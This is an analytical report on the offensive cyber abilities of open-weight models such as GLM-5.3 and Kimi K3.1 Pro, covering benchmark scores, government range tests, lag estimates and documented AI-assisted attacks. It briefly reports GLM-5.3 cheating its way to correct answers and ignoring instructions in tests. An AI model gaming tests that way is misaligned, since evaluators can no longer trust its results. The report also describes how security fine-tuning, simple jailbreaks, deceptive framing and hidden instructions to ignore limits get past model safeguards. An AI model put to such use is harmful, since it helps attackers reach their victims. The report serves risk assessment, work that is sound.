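The GLM models are much larger and closer to the current frontier. Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3* confirms that it shares a base with GLM-5.2 and says that "every gain comes from post-training" (all the training after the base model is complete). Comparing the two therefore holds the base constant.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
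| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: developing exploits for real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploit tasks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

The largest gains came in exploiting flaws, which is more dangerous than finding them. That ability more than doubled from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 was already good at finding flaws, so there was less room to improve there. But ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so a score of 54.4 percent doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 finished more than half of the exploits. On ExploitGym it still failed about 85 percent of the tasks. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* also stresses that GLM-5.3 remains well behind Anthropic's model at building exploits, though the article identifies that model as Mythos 5. Z.AI ran most of these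 security tests itself.

It is less clear what kind of training produced the gain. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.AI deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In the model card, Z.AI calls the security ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than it expected. Both accounts could be true if practice at finding flaws also made the model better at exploiting them. But Z.AI also improved the model's general programming, and its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 46.2 to 66.9 percent. GLM-5.3 is therefore not a narrow cyber model, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from the security practice.

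An earlier pair of GLM models offers similar evidence. *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, published by Vincenzo Iozzo in May 2026, compared several open models with Anthropic's Opus at finding software bugs. GLM-5.1, which has the same base as GLM-5, stood out by matching Opus throughout. Iozzo concluded that post-training matters more than architecture, the way a network's parts are arranged. But architecture is only one aspect of a model's base. Two models with the same architecture can differ enormously in how much they learned during pre-training, so Iozzo's finding doesn't show that good post-training can make up for a weak base.

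Iozzo also found that a good harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, closed most of the gap between the open models and Opus on harder targets. OpenAI had gained very little from changing the harness around gpt-oss. The results may differ because the two tests used different models and tasks. But OpenAI had also tried only fairly simple harnesses, so it may have missed some of what gpt-oss could do.

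### How security training weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning on security material can also make a model easier to misuse, whether or not it becomes more skilled. For *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) trained four small open models on material that described attacks but contained no working malicious code. They tested how often the models gave inappropriate or harmful answers to hostile prompts. The table shows the results for prompt injection, in which the user writes text meant to override the model's rules.

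| Model | Failures before training | Failures after training | After training with added safety warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% | 72.0% | 4.2% |

Failure rates rose in all seven categories the researchers tested, but these rates measure more than lost refusals. The misinformation category, for example, includes cases in which a model recommends software packages that don't exist, which is more a matter of accuracy than of willingness. The prompt-injection results are better evidence that the models had stopped resisting harmful instructions.

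None of this shows that the models became better at hacking. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), an earlier study using the same training material, found that fine-tuned models scored up to 92.5 percent on a test of security knowledge while becoming less safe, but the test only measured how well they answered questions. The earlier experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat showed that fine-tuning can make models less safe even when the training material isn't hostile. Fraser et al. (2025) add that most well-meaning developers are probably unaware of this risk.

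When ElZemity and colleagues added warnings and legal context to the training material, most failure rates fell below those of the original models, though the rate for misinformation did not. This helps a company that wants to build a security assistant without weakening its safeguards, but it doesn't protect against someone who wants to remove them, because that person can leave the warnings out.

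### Does narrow training matter more than the base model?

One interpretation of these studies is that narrow training can produce dangerous models cheaply. The best evidence is xOffense, in which a model with 32 billion parameters solved more than twice as many tasks as one with 405 billion. Hackphyr gives some support too, since it outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo in every scenario. If this interpretation is right, officials who watch only the largest developers will miss many dangerous models.

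The rival interpretation is that the base model limits how capable a model can become, and fine-tuning can only bring it closer to that limit. OpenAI's study supports this, because a team with some of the best training methods could hardly improve gpt-oss at security. GPT-4's lead over Hackphyr on the hardest network is also consistent with this interpretation. On this view, a capable general model is a greater concern than a small one fine-tuned for attack.

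The GLM results don't fully fit either view. They show that a model can still be far below its best possible performance after its developer has finished and released it, but not that the improvement was cheap. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.AI began training the base of the original GLM-5 on 27 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Someone who downloads the weights can skip that work but would still have to repeat the later training, and the model card doesn't give its cost.

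The disagreement probably stems partly from how much relevant training each model had already had. Hackphyr started from a model that played worse than chance, so even modest training could help a great deal. OpenAI started from one that had already been trained to work independently for long stretches. But GLM-5.2 was also a finished model and still had a lot to gain, so the amount and quality of the further training must matter too. The choice of test must also matter, because ExploitBench can register small improvements that OpenAI's cyber ranges could not.

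The CyberPal study comes closest to testing the two views against each other, because the IBM team gave similar training to four models of different sizes. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 73 percent across the nine tests, while the models with 8, 14 and 20 billion parameters averaged 80, 82 and 80 percent. Size made almost no difference beyond 8 billion parameters, which suggests that size alone doesn't set a ceiling on performance, at least for answering security questions. Writing a working exploit and correcting it when it fails may require a much more capable base model.

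The missing experiment is the same comparison for attacks. Researchers would take several base models, from weak to very strong, give them identical security training and test them before and after on realistic targets. The best current general models would attempt the same targets with the same harness. If narrow training matters most, the weaker models should come close to the stronger ones after training. If the base model limits what training can achieve, the stronger models should keep their lead, and the weaker ones should stop improving however long the training continues.

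Earlier research doesn't answer this question. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the studies it covered did not use specialised security models. Their makers typically don't publish them, and the published ones often can't use tools. Z.AI could answer part of it by giving one copy of GLM-5.2 only the security practice and another only the general programming practice, then comparing how well they write exploits.

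Until someone runs such experiments, a developer shouldn't assume that a model is safe because it is small, or because fine-tuning added little to gpt-oss. The results so far suggest looking most carefully at strong general models with little security training. They may have the most unused ability, and testing the released version won't measure it.

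## Comparing the model with what anyone can already download

A large gain from fine-tuning may add nothing to what attackers can do. If a developer doubles its model's score but a better model is already free to download, attackers have little reason to choose the new one. The developer therefore needs to compare its model with a baseline, the best alternative already available to the people in its threat profiles. For a model with public weights, the obvious baseline is the strongest open-weight model.

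That baseline changes every couple of months. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for security work when Z.AI released it in June 2026, and Kimi K3 did better in July. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first in September. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached a level that British testers had not seen in any open model before. A team that picks its baseline at the start of a six-month project may be comparing its model with one attackers no longer use by the end.

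### Turning a score into months

A score of 32 percent on a hacking test means little to an official who has to decide how worried to be. Researchers often convert such scores into a time lag between open and closed models. They find the closed model whose score an open model matches, then count the months between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones in general ability. For each open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Amazon published its Ergo model on 1 December, 175 days behind. Among older releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

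The lag depends on when the count stops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so by then people who relied on open models were 93 days behind. The 64-day figure measures how quickly a capability spread, while the 93-day figure measures how far behind open models were on that date. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models were further behind the best models in existence.

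General ability is only a rough guide to hacking ability, so British and American government testers measure the second directly.

### British and American tests of GLM-5.2

UK AISI published its first analysis of the cyber lag in July 2026. It tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, analysing compiled software and cryptography. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years in the field, 19 suit those with three to ten years, and 8 suit experts with more than ten.

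Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, overall and at each of the four difficulty levels. Its average doesn't seem to come from doing better on easy tasks and worse on hard ones, although there were only eight expert tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models even when it was new.

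UK AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. Two open models are a small sample for inferring a trend, but the later results described below also fall mostly within 4 to 7 months.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though all 70 might fail at the same step. On tasks that both models in each comparison solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The testers ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

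CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published the same month, also found that the model's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI used a method adapted from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together and places the models on a single scale. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

odds for model A ÷ odds for model B = 10^((score of A − score of B) / 400)

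If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher would solve it about 91 percent of the time. Such a scale lets testers compare models that have not all taken the same tests, which helps when they replace tests that have become too easy.

The individual scores show something that the lag in months conceals.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
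| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, was two months older than GLM-5.2 but scored more than two and a half times as high on ExploitBench. Closed models had improved sharply that spring. A four-month lag can therefore mean a small or a very large difference in ability, depending on how fast closed models have been improving. UK AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the spring's jump.

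### Kimi K3 and the difference between progress and success

UK AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, shortly before the company was due to publish the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. The table adds the American models' average ExploitBench score from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

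| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws that led to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The test gives credit for partial progress toward its last stage, full code execution, where an attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 earned 32 percent of the available credit without once reaching that stage. The value of that score depends on who has the model, because a partial exploit may be almost useless to a novice who cannot finish it but could be quite useful to a skilled attacker.

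The one complete attack on the range is more worrying than the average result, because a criminal who can target many poorly defended companies doesn't need a tool that works every time. But one success in ten runs is weak evidence, and another ten could easily have produced none or three.

The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into months. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability relied on ExploitBench alone.

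### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with Mythos 5

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot introduced the model in late October 2026 and published its weights less than two weeks later.

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges, all with stronger security than the earlier ones. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) describes one of them, Doing Life, as a simulation of a small company that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. Both models used the same tools and had no internet connection.

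In *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Martin (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close. Neither model broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, although two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had already done so.

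The runs support only the institute's own wording, that the two models perform comparably. With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and with two in ten, from about 3 to 56 percent, so the results don't show that Kimi is the better attacker. Comparable performance is still a large change from July, when Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models, though the two Kimi models can't be compared step by step because the later tests used new cyber ranges.

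Each successful attack cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and those cost about the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on Doing Life. Both amounts are tiny compared with a typical ransom demand.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to alter it. For Mythos 5, they needed a version with its safeguards disabled. Testing without safeguards is the right way to compare ability, but an ordinary criminal would have to use the version that Anthropic controls, with its safeguards on. Kimi is therefore probably much more useful to such a person than a closed model of equal skill.

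### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has used its index of cyber ability to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The top open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI had found in May that open models lagged by an average of four months in general ability.

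Epoch's cyber estimate is at the upper end of UK AISI's range, and part of the difference may come from how each organisation counts. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, say the estimate compares today's best open model with the closed models of six to seven months ago. If Epoch counted back from October rather than August, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, the gap between releases would be four to five months.

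The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks covering various abilities, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide. UK AISI keeps its ranges private, whereas ExploitBench is public.

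Evidence conflicts on whether open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. Epoch's figures suggest that they do, as do the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind in general ability but about five months behind on the British ranges. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was six months behind overall but four months behind in cyber ability. An assessor therefore shouldn't estimate the cyber lag from a general index, or assume that the same correction will suit every model.

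### Preparation time

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders what UK AISI calls preparation time. While only closed models have a capability, defenders with access to them can find and repair weaknesses, and developers can monitor other users. Once an open model catches up, anyone can use the capability without being monitored.

For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of a comparable model in November, so the preparation time was about five months. It was slightly shorter against attackers willing to use Moonshot's own service, which offered the model from late October. When the institute tested the model through that service, the model refused no requests either.

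The example applies only to defenders who could use Mythos 5 during those months, and many could not. Anthropic restricts access to it, and Martin reports that in June the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. A hospital in Europe might therefore have had to prepare without the model, though it could still have installed security updates and tightened its logins.

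Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete exploits and had no meaningful safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it fits the ExploitBench scores. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent in Z.AI's own test, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent in CAISI's. That gap is about the same as the three-point difference between the two organisations' scores for GLM-5.2.

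Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If the lag stays at four to seven months, open models would catch up between April and July 2027 with the closed models of December 2026, including the two that broke into Zero Energy. The forecast depends on developers continuing to publish the weights of their strongest models, which technical trends and past lags don't guarantee.

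### What cyber ranges can and cannot show

A range tests whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself, choosing each step based on the result of the last. A model may do well on short tasks that test each skill separately yet lose track of what it is doing after several hours, so ranges provide the best laboratory evidence about autonomous attacks. But their designers leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult.

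The Last Ones begins after the attacker has got into the network. Its designers built in a route to the end, so a model never wastes time on a target that has no way through. No one monitors the network, and actions that would set off alarms in a real company carry no penalty. The newer ranges add antivirus software and other basic protections but still have no human defenders, and the institute cautions that its results don't necessarily show that a model could compromise a well-defended network. Tests on real software, such as Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox security fixes, avoid some of these simplifications.

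The missing defences weaken claims about real companies more than they weaken estimates of the lag. Two models that attack the same undefended network have the same advantages, so comparing them can still be fair unless one is much easier to detect. A live defender would catch that model sooner, but the range would not show the difference.

A range also stops being informative when it is too easy or too hard. By the summer of 2026, four closed models and Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones at least once, so it was becoming less useful for distinguishing the best models. Zero Energy is so hard that it doesn't distinguish Kimi K3.1 Pro from Mythos 5, just as OpenAI's ranges were too hard for gpt-oss. When a model stalls, testers may be unable to tell whether it lacks a particular hacking skill or can't sustain a plan for long enough. Fine-tuning on security tasks might supply the missing skill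 but do little to help the model sustain a plan.

Some features of the tests make open models look less capable than they are. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and says it probably understated their ability slightly. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place. This may have made little difference, since GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. Neither organization first fine-tuned the models for hacking, which a determined attacker might do.

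Other published scores can make a model look more reliable than it is. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, a security research company. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but "at least once" could mean one success in many attempts. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it reached some answers by cheating. Testers need to read the records of successful runs before they count them.

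### Where this leaves a narrow model

General open models may already be more capable at attack than a model fine-tuned for it. The published results for xOffense, Hackphyr and CyberPal 2.0 give no reason to think that any of them could complete a range like Doing Life, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has done so without any specialised training by its users. A developer can find out which is more capable only by running its own model and the best current open models on the same tests.

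A narrow model that scores lower than the strongest open models can still matter if it is much smaller. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 3 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 32 gigabytes and can run on a well-equipped workstation. Attackers can rent a large model from a hosting company, but the company may notice what they are doing and cut them off. The developer of a small model should therefore compare it with open models of similar size as well as with the strongest ones.

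The narrow model may also be better at one skill and worse at everything else. A general model that gets stuck at step 17 of an attack might get further with help from a small specialized model that is good at that step, so the developer should compare the models on each skill as well as on their overall scores. The baseline should also include fine-tuned versions of the rival open models, since further training improved GLM-5.3 so much.

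If the developer starts from one of the strongest open models, however, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, almost any gain in hacking skill would put a new capability within everyone's reach, because the starting model is already at the baseline. Suppose the best open models are five months behind the closed ones, and fine-tuning produces a model only two months behind. Publishing it would give defenders who were counting on the five-month gap about three months less to prepare.

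## Checking test results against real software and real attacks

Losing three months of preparation time matters only if attackers would use those months to do harm, and benchmark scores can't show whether they would. The tests give the model much of what a real attacker would have to find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, explains that CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym all describe the flaw to the model. ExploitGym also switches off standard security protections. ExploitBench leaves them on, but even a model that earns full marks is still confined to the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer.

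An attacker with a working exploit still has to reach a victim and profit from the attack. Many attackers never need an exploit, because a stolen password or a badly configured server lets them in. An increase in a model's exploit skill may therefore change little, and a model that writes exploits badly can still help with other steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that exploits developed at scale are a smaller danger than AI's ability to speed up and widen every stage of an attack.

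### Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox

When open-source developers fix a security flaw, the fixed code often becomes public before users receive the update. Skilled attackers have always been able to exploit this interval, called the patch gap, but doing so took a lot of time and expertise. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the work instead.

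The team tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker and gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, gaining access to files on the user's computer. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. But the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic offline environment and running preliminary tests. That is at least $17,000 per success across the six versions. The better guide depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to attack once has to pay for much of the preparation, while a group that attacks every new release pays for it only once. Anyone who buys or copies that group's setup may pay almost nothing for it.

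The team spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser and failed to compromise it. GLM-5.3 had earned more than half the marks on ExploitBench, which only tests flaws in one part of Chrome, so such a score evidently doesn't mean that a model can compromise the whole browser. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open model might still succeed, and they mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public a few days later.

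In an earlier test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Six out of six does not make GLM-5.3 the better model, because Epoch AI counted whole releases and Anthropic counted individual fixes. The two teams also set different goals: access to files in one case and the ability to run code in the other. An attacker needs only one usable fix per release. Suppose a model can exploit any given fix with a probability of 8/18, and a release contains five fixes. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

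1 − (10/18)^5 ≈ 95 percent

Keeping source code private gives limited protection. Anthropic's model also produced eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose code isn't public. Epoch AI hasn't tried the same with an open model.

No provider's safeguards, including Z.AI's, interrupted the Firefox experiment. The researchers described their work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. Hosting companies therefore seem unlikely at present to cut off attackers who rent a large model. The result agrees with tests by Fasano and colleagues, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts but failed against Anthropic's protected models.

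The experiment had no real victims. An attacker would still have to bring Firefox users within reach, and a company's security staff might notice what followed. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it in the version of 27 October, so later attempts should be harder. Even with these limits, the experiment is the best evidence so far that an open model's skill extends to current software with some 200 million users. That evidence concerns a general model, though, since the researchers used GLM-5.3 through ordinary providers and did not need a version fine-tuned for hacking.

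### Attacks that investigators have documented

Incident reports show what criminals and governments have done, though usually in less detail. In August 2026 Dream, an Israeli security company, reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used open-source AI models to attack Taiwan's government. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes the attack as the first publicly known case of its kind. The system corrected its own mistakes and changed its approach during the operation.

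The attack began on 1 July and lasted four days, according to ThreatCluster's *China-Linked Hackers Conduct First Autonomous Cyberattack on Taiwan Using AI*, an automated news summary. The hackers compromised 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Their targets included Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Reports differ on how independently the AI worked. CyberScoop called the attack "near-autonomous" in its headline, while SecureWorld titled its article *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. According to SecureWorld, the evidence points to a Chinese-language operator, but neither Taiwan nor Dream has formally confirmed who was responsible.

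These accounts describe freely available models, and none shows a fine-tuned one. ThreatCluster reports that the attackers misled the model about the purpose of the work to get past its safeguards. This suggests that its refusals were still in place, since people with a model built for attack would probably not have needed to mislead it. It doesn't prove that the model wasn't fine-tuned for attack, because a model can gain hacking skill through fine-tuning and keep some of its refusals.

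Trend Micro, a security company, describes an earlier campaign in which a group broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Leaked conversations show an AI agent helping the group from the first entry to the movement through the networks, and in some cases the group stole data. Here too, there is no sign that the attackers used a model fine-tuned for the purpose.

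An AI agent that acts independently won't necessarily succeed in its attacks. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own targets after a single instruction from a person. It could survey and attack many systems quickly, but ordinary careful configuration stopped it.

AI companies can also study misuse by examining what their own customers ask for. Anthropic's latest account, published in September 2026, covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. They used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the company's general models. The more capable Fable and Mythos models came up in only one case, an attempt at illicit distillation. So none of these attacks used a fine-tuned cyber model, and the attackers evidently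 found less capable general models useful enough.

Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't indicate how common such misuse is. The company also tries to estimate uplift by asking how far AI increased an operation's speed, scale and depth. That is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but nobody can observe how the same attackers would have done without AI. For example, a group that attacks more companies than it did last year may be able to do so partly because it hired more people.

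Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini and of other companies' tools. In November it described attacks by AI agents as having crossed "a significant threshold". This judgement is about how much the AI does by itself and doesn't imply that anyone has fine-tuned the model, since the Taiwan attackers seem to have managed with models that anyone can download.

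OpenAI was less alarmed in October 2025, when it reported that attackers were adding its models to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from them. That finding also concerned OpenAI's general models, and both open and closed models have improved greatly since.

None of these reports can show how often attackers use models they run privately, where no provider can see them. A victim's records may preserve an attacker's commands, but they don't normally show which model wrote them, let alone whether that model was fine-tuned. Dream found its evidence in an archive of 1,395 files, and without it investigators might have taken the Taiwan operation for an ordinary intrusion. The known cases therefore overrepresent closed models and careless attackers. The lack of a confirmed attack with a fine-tuned model is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

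### Chatbots sold to criminals

Criminal chatbots may be an example of fine-tuned models in real use. SC Media's *Weaponized LLMs escalating cybersecurity risks* lists FraudGPT, GhostGPT and DarkGPT, which sellers offer on the dark web and Telegram from $75 a month. The sellers promise help with fraudulent messages, exploits and disguising malicious code. Some of the chatbots come with dashboards and customer support, like ordinary business software.

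A seller's description is poor evidence of which model a product actually runs on. Renaming an existing model costs far less than training a new one, and buyers can't easily tell the difference. They are also unlikely to complain to the police if the product isn't what the seller described.

Several different products have used the name WormGPT, the best known among these services. The security company SlashNext drew attention to the original in 2023. Its seller said that it was based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and trained on material about malicious software. If that was true, the first WormGPT was a fine-tuned model, though a very weak one by current standards. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later versions and found that one ran on Grok, a model from xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Both services gave their models hidden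 instructions to ignore their usual limits. Cato Networks thought that some fine-tuning was possible but did not demonstrate it.

SC Media's article on criminal chatbots also cites a finding by Cisco that fine-tuned models are 22 times more likely than their base models to produce harmful output. Cisco tested models adapted for fields such as healthcare and law. The finding is further evidence that fine-tuning weakens safeguards, but it doesn't show that anyone fine-tuned FraudGPT or that the service is good at hacking.

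It matters to someone assessing a release whether a chatbot runs on a closed or an open model. A provider can cut off a service that secretly relies on its closed model, but the owner of a service built on an open model can keep it running and switch whenever a better model appears. Criminals who sold access to Mixtral in 2025 could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro today without any training of their own. Counting new chatbot names is therefore a poor way to measure how quickly dangerous fine-tuned models are spreading. To measure that, researchers would have to identify the model underlying each service and test whether it does better than the unmodified original.

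### Many more flaws, and a steady share exploited

Flaws are easier to count than attacks. Clubic's November 2026 article *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software flaws were publicly recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

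Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws. At 1.4 percent, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers have used, compared with fewer than 700 in a year with fewer than 50,000. The true figure for 2026 may well be higher, because investigators sometimes discover exploitation long after a flaw becomes public. Neither number measures harm, because attackers may use one flaw against thousands of organisations and another against a single target.

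Most of the increase is in finding flaws, a separate skill from exploiting them. Epoch AI looked at 21 large organisations and found that the number of their serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. The jump coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, which these organisations were using through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. The jump may not mean that the new model was much better at finding flaws, because spending rose at the same time, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

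Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provide some support for the second explanation. Its developers had already checked the code heavily, reportedly with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. On other projects, the model's main advantage may have been fewer false alarms, which saves reviewers a lot of time.

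The evidence of progress in exploitation is clearer. On Epoch AI's combined index, which mostly measures how well models build exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Building exploits is the skill that worries people most, and the growth in recorded flaws is a poor guide to it, because extra spending on searches could have raised the number of flaws without any improvement in exploits, and the skill could have improved sharply even if the number had stayed the same.

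Defenders account for much of the rise. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, according to Axios. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume.

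Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that making flaws easier to find will favour defenders in the end. An attacker could once spend months looking for a single flaw that the developers had missed. That effort is no longer worthwhile if AI lets the developers find nearly all of them. The argument is plausible for a well-staffed project such as Firefox, but it depends on repairs reaching users in time. In Epoch AI's experiment, Firefox's published repairs helped the attacker.

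So many critical flaws were disclosed in October 2026 that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) mentions the disclosures about GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, and a flaw known as PHP2Shell. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that security incident responders were under strain. At the end of the month, there was news of a major incident at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, though Lambert points out that the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of thefts.

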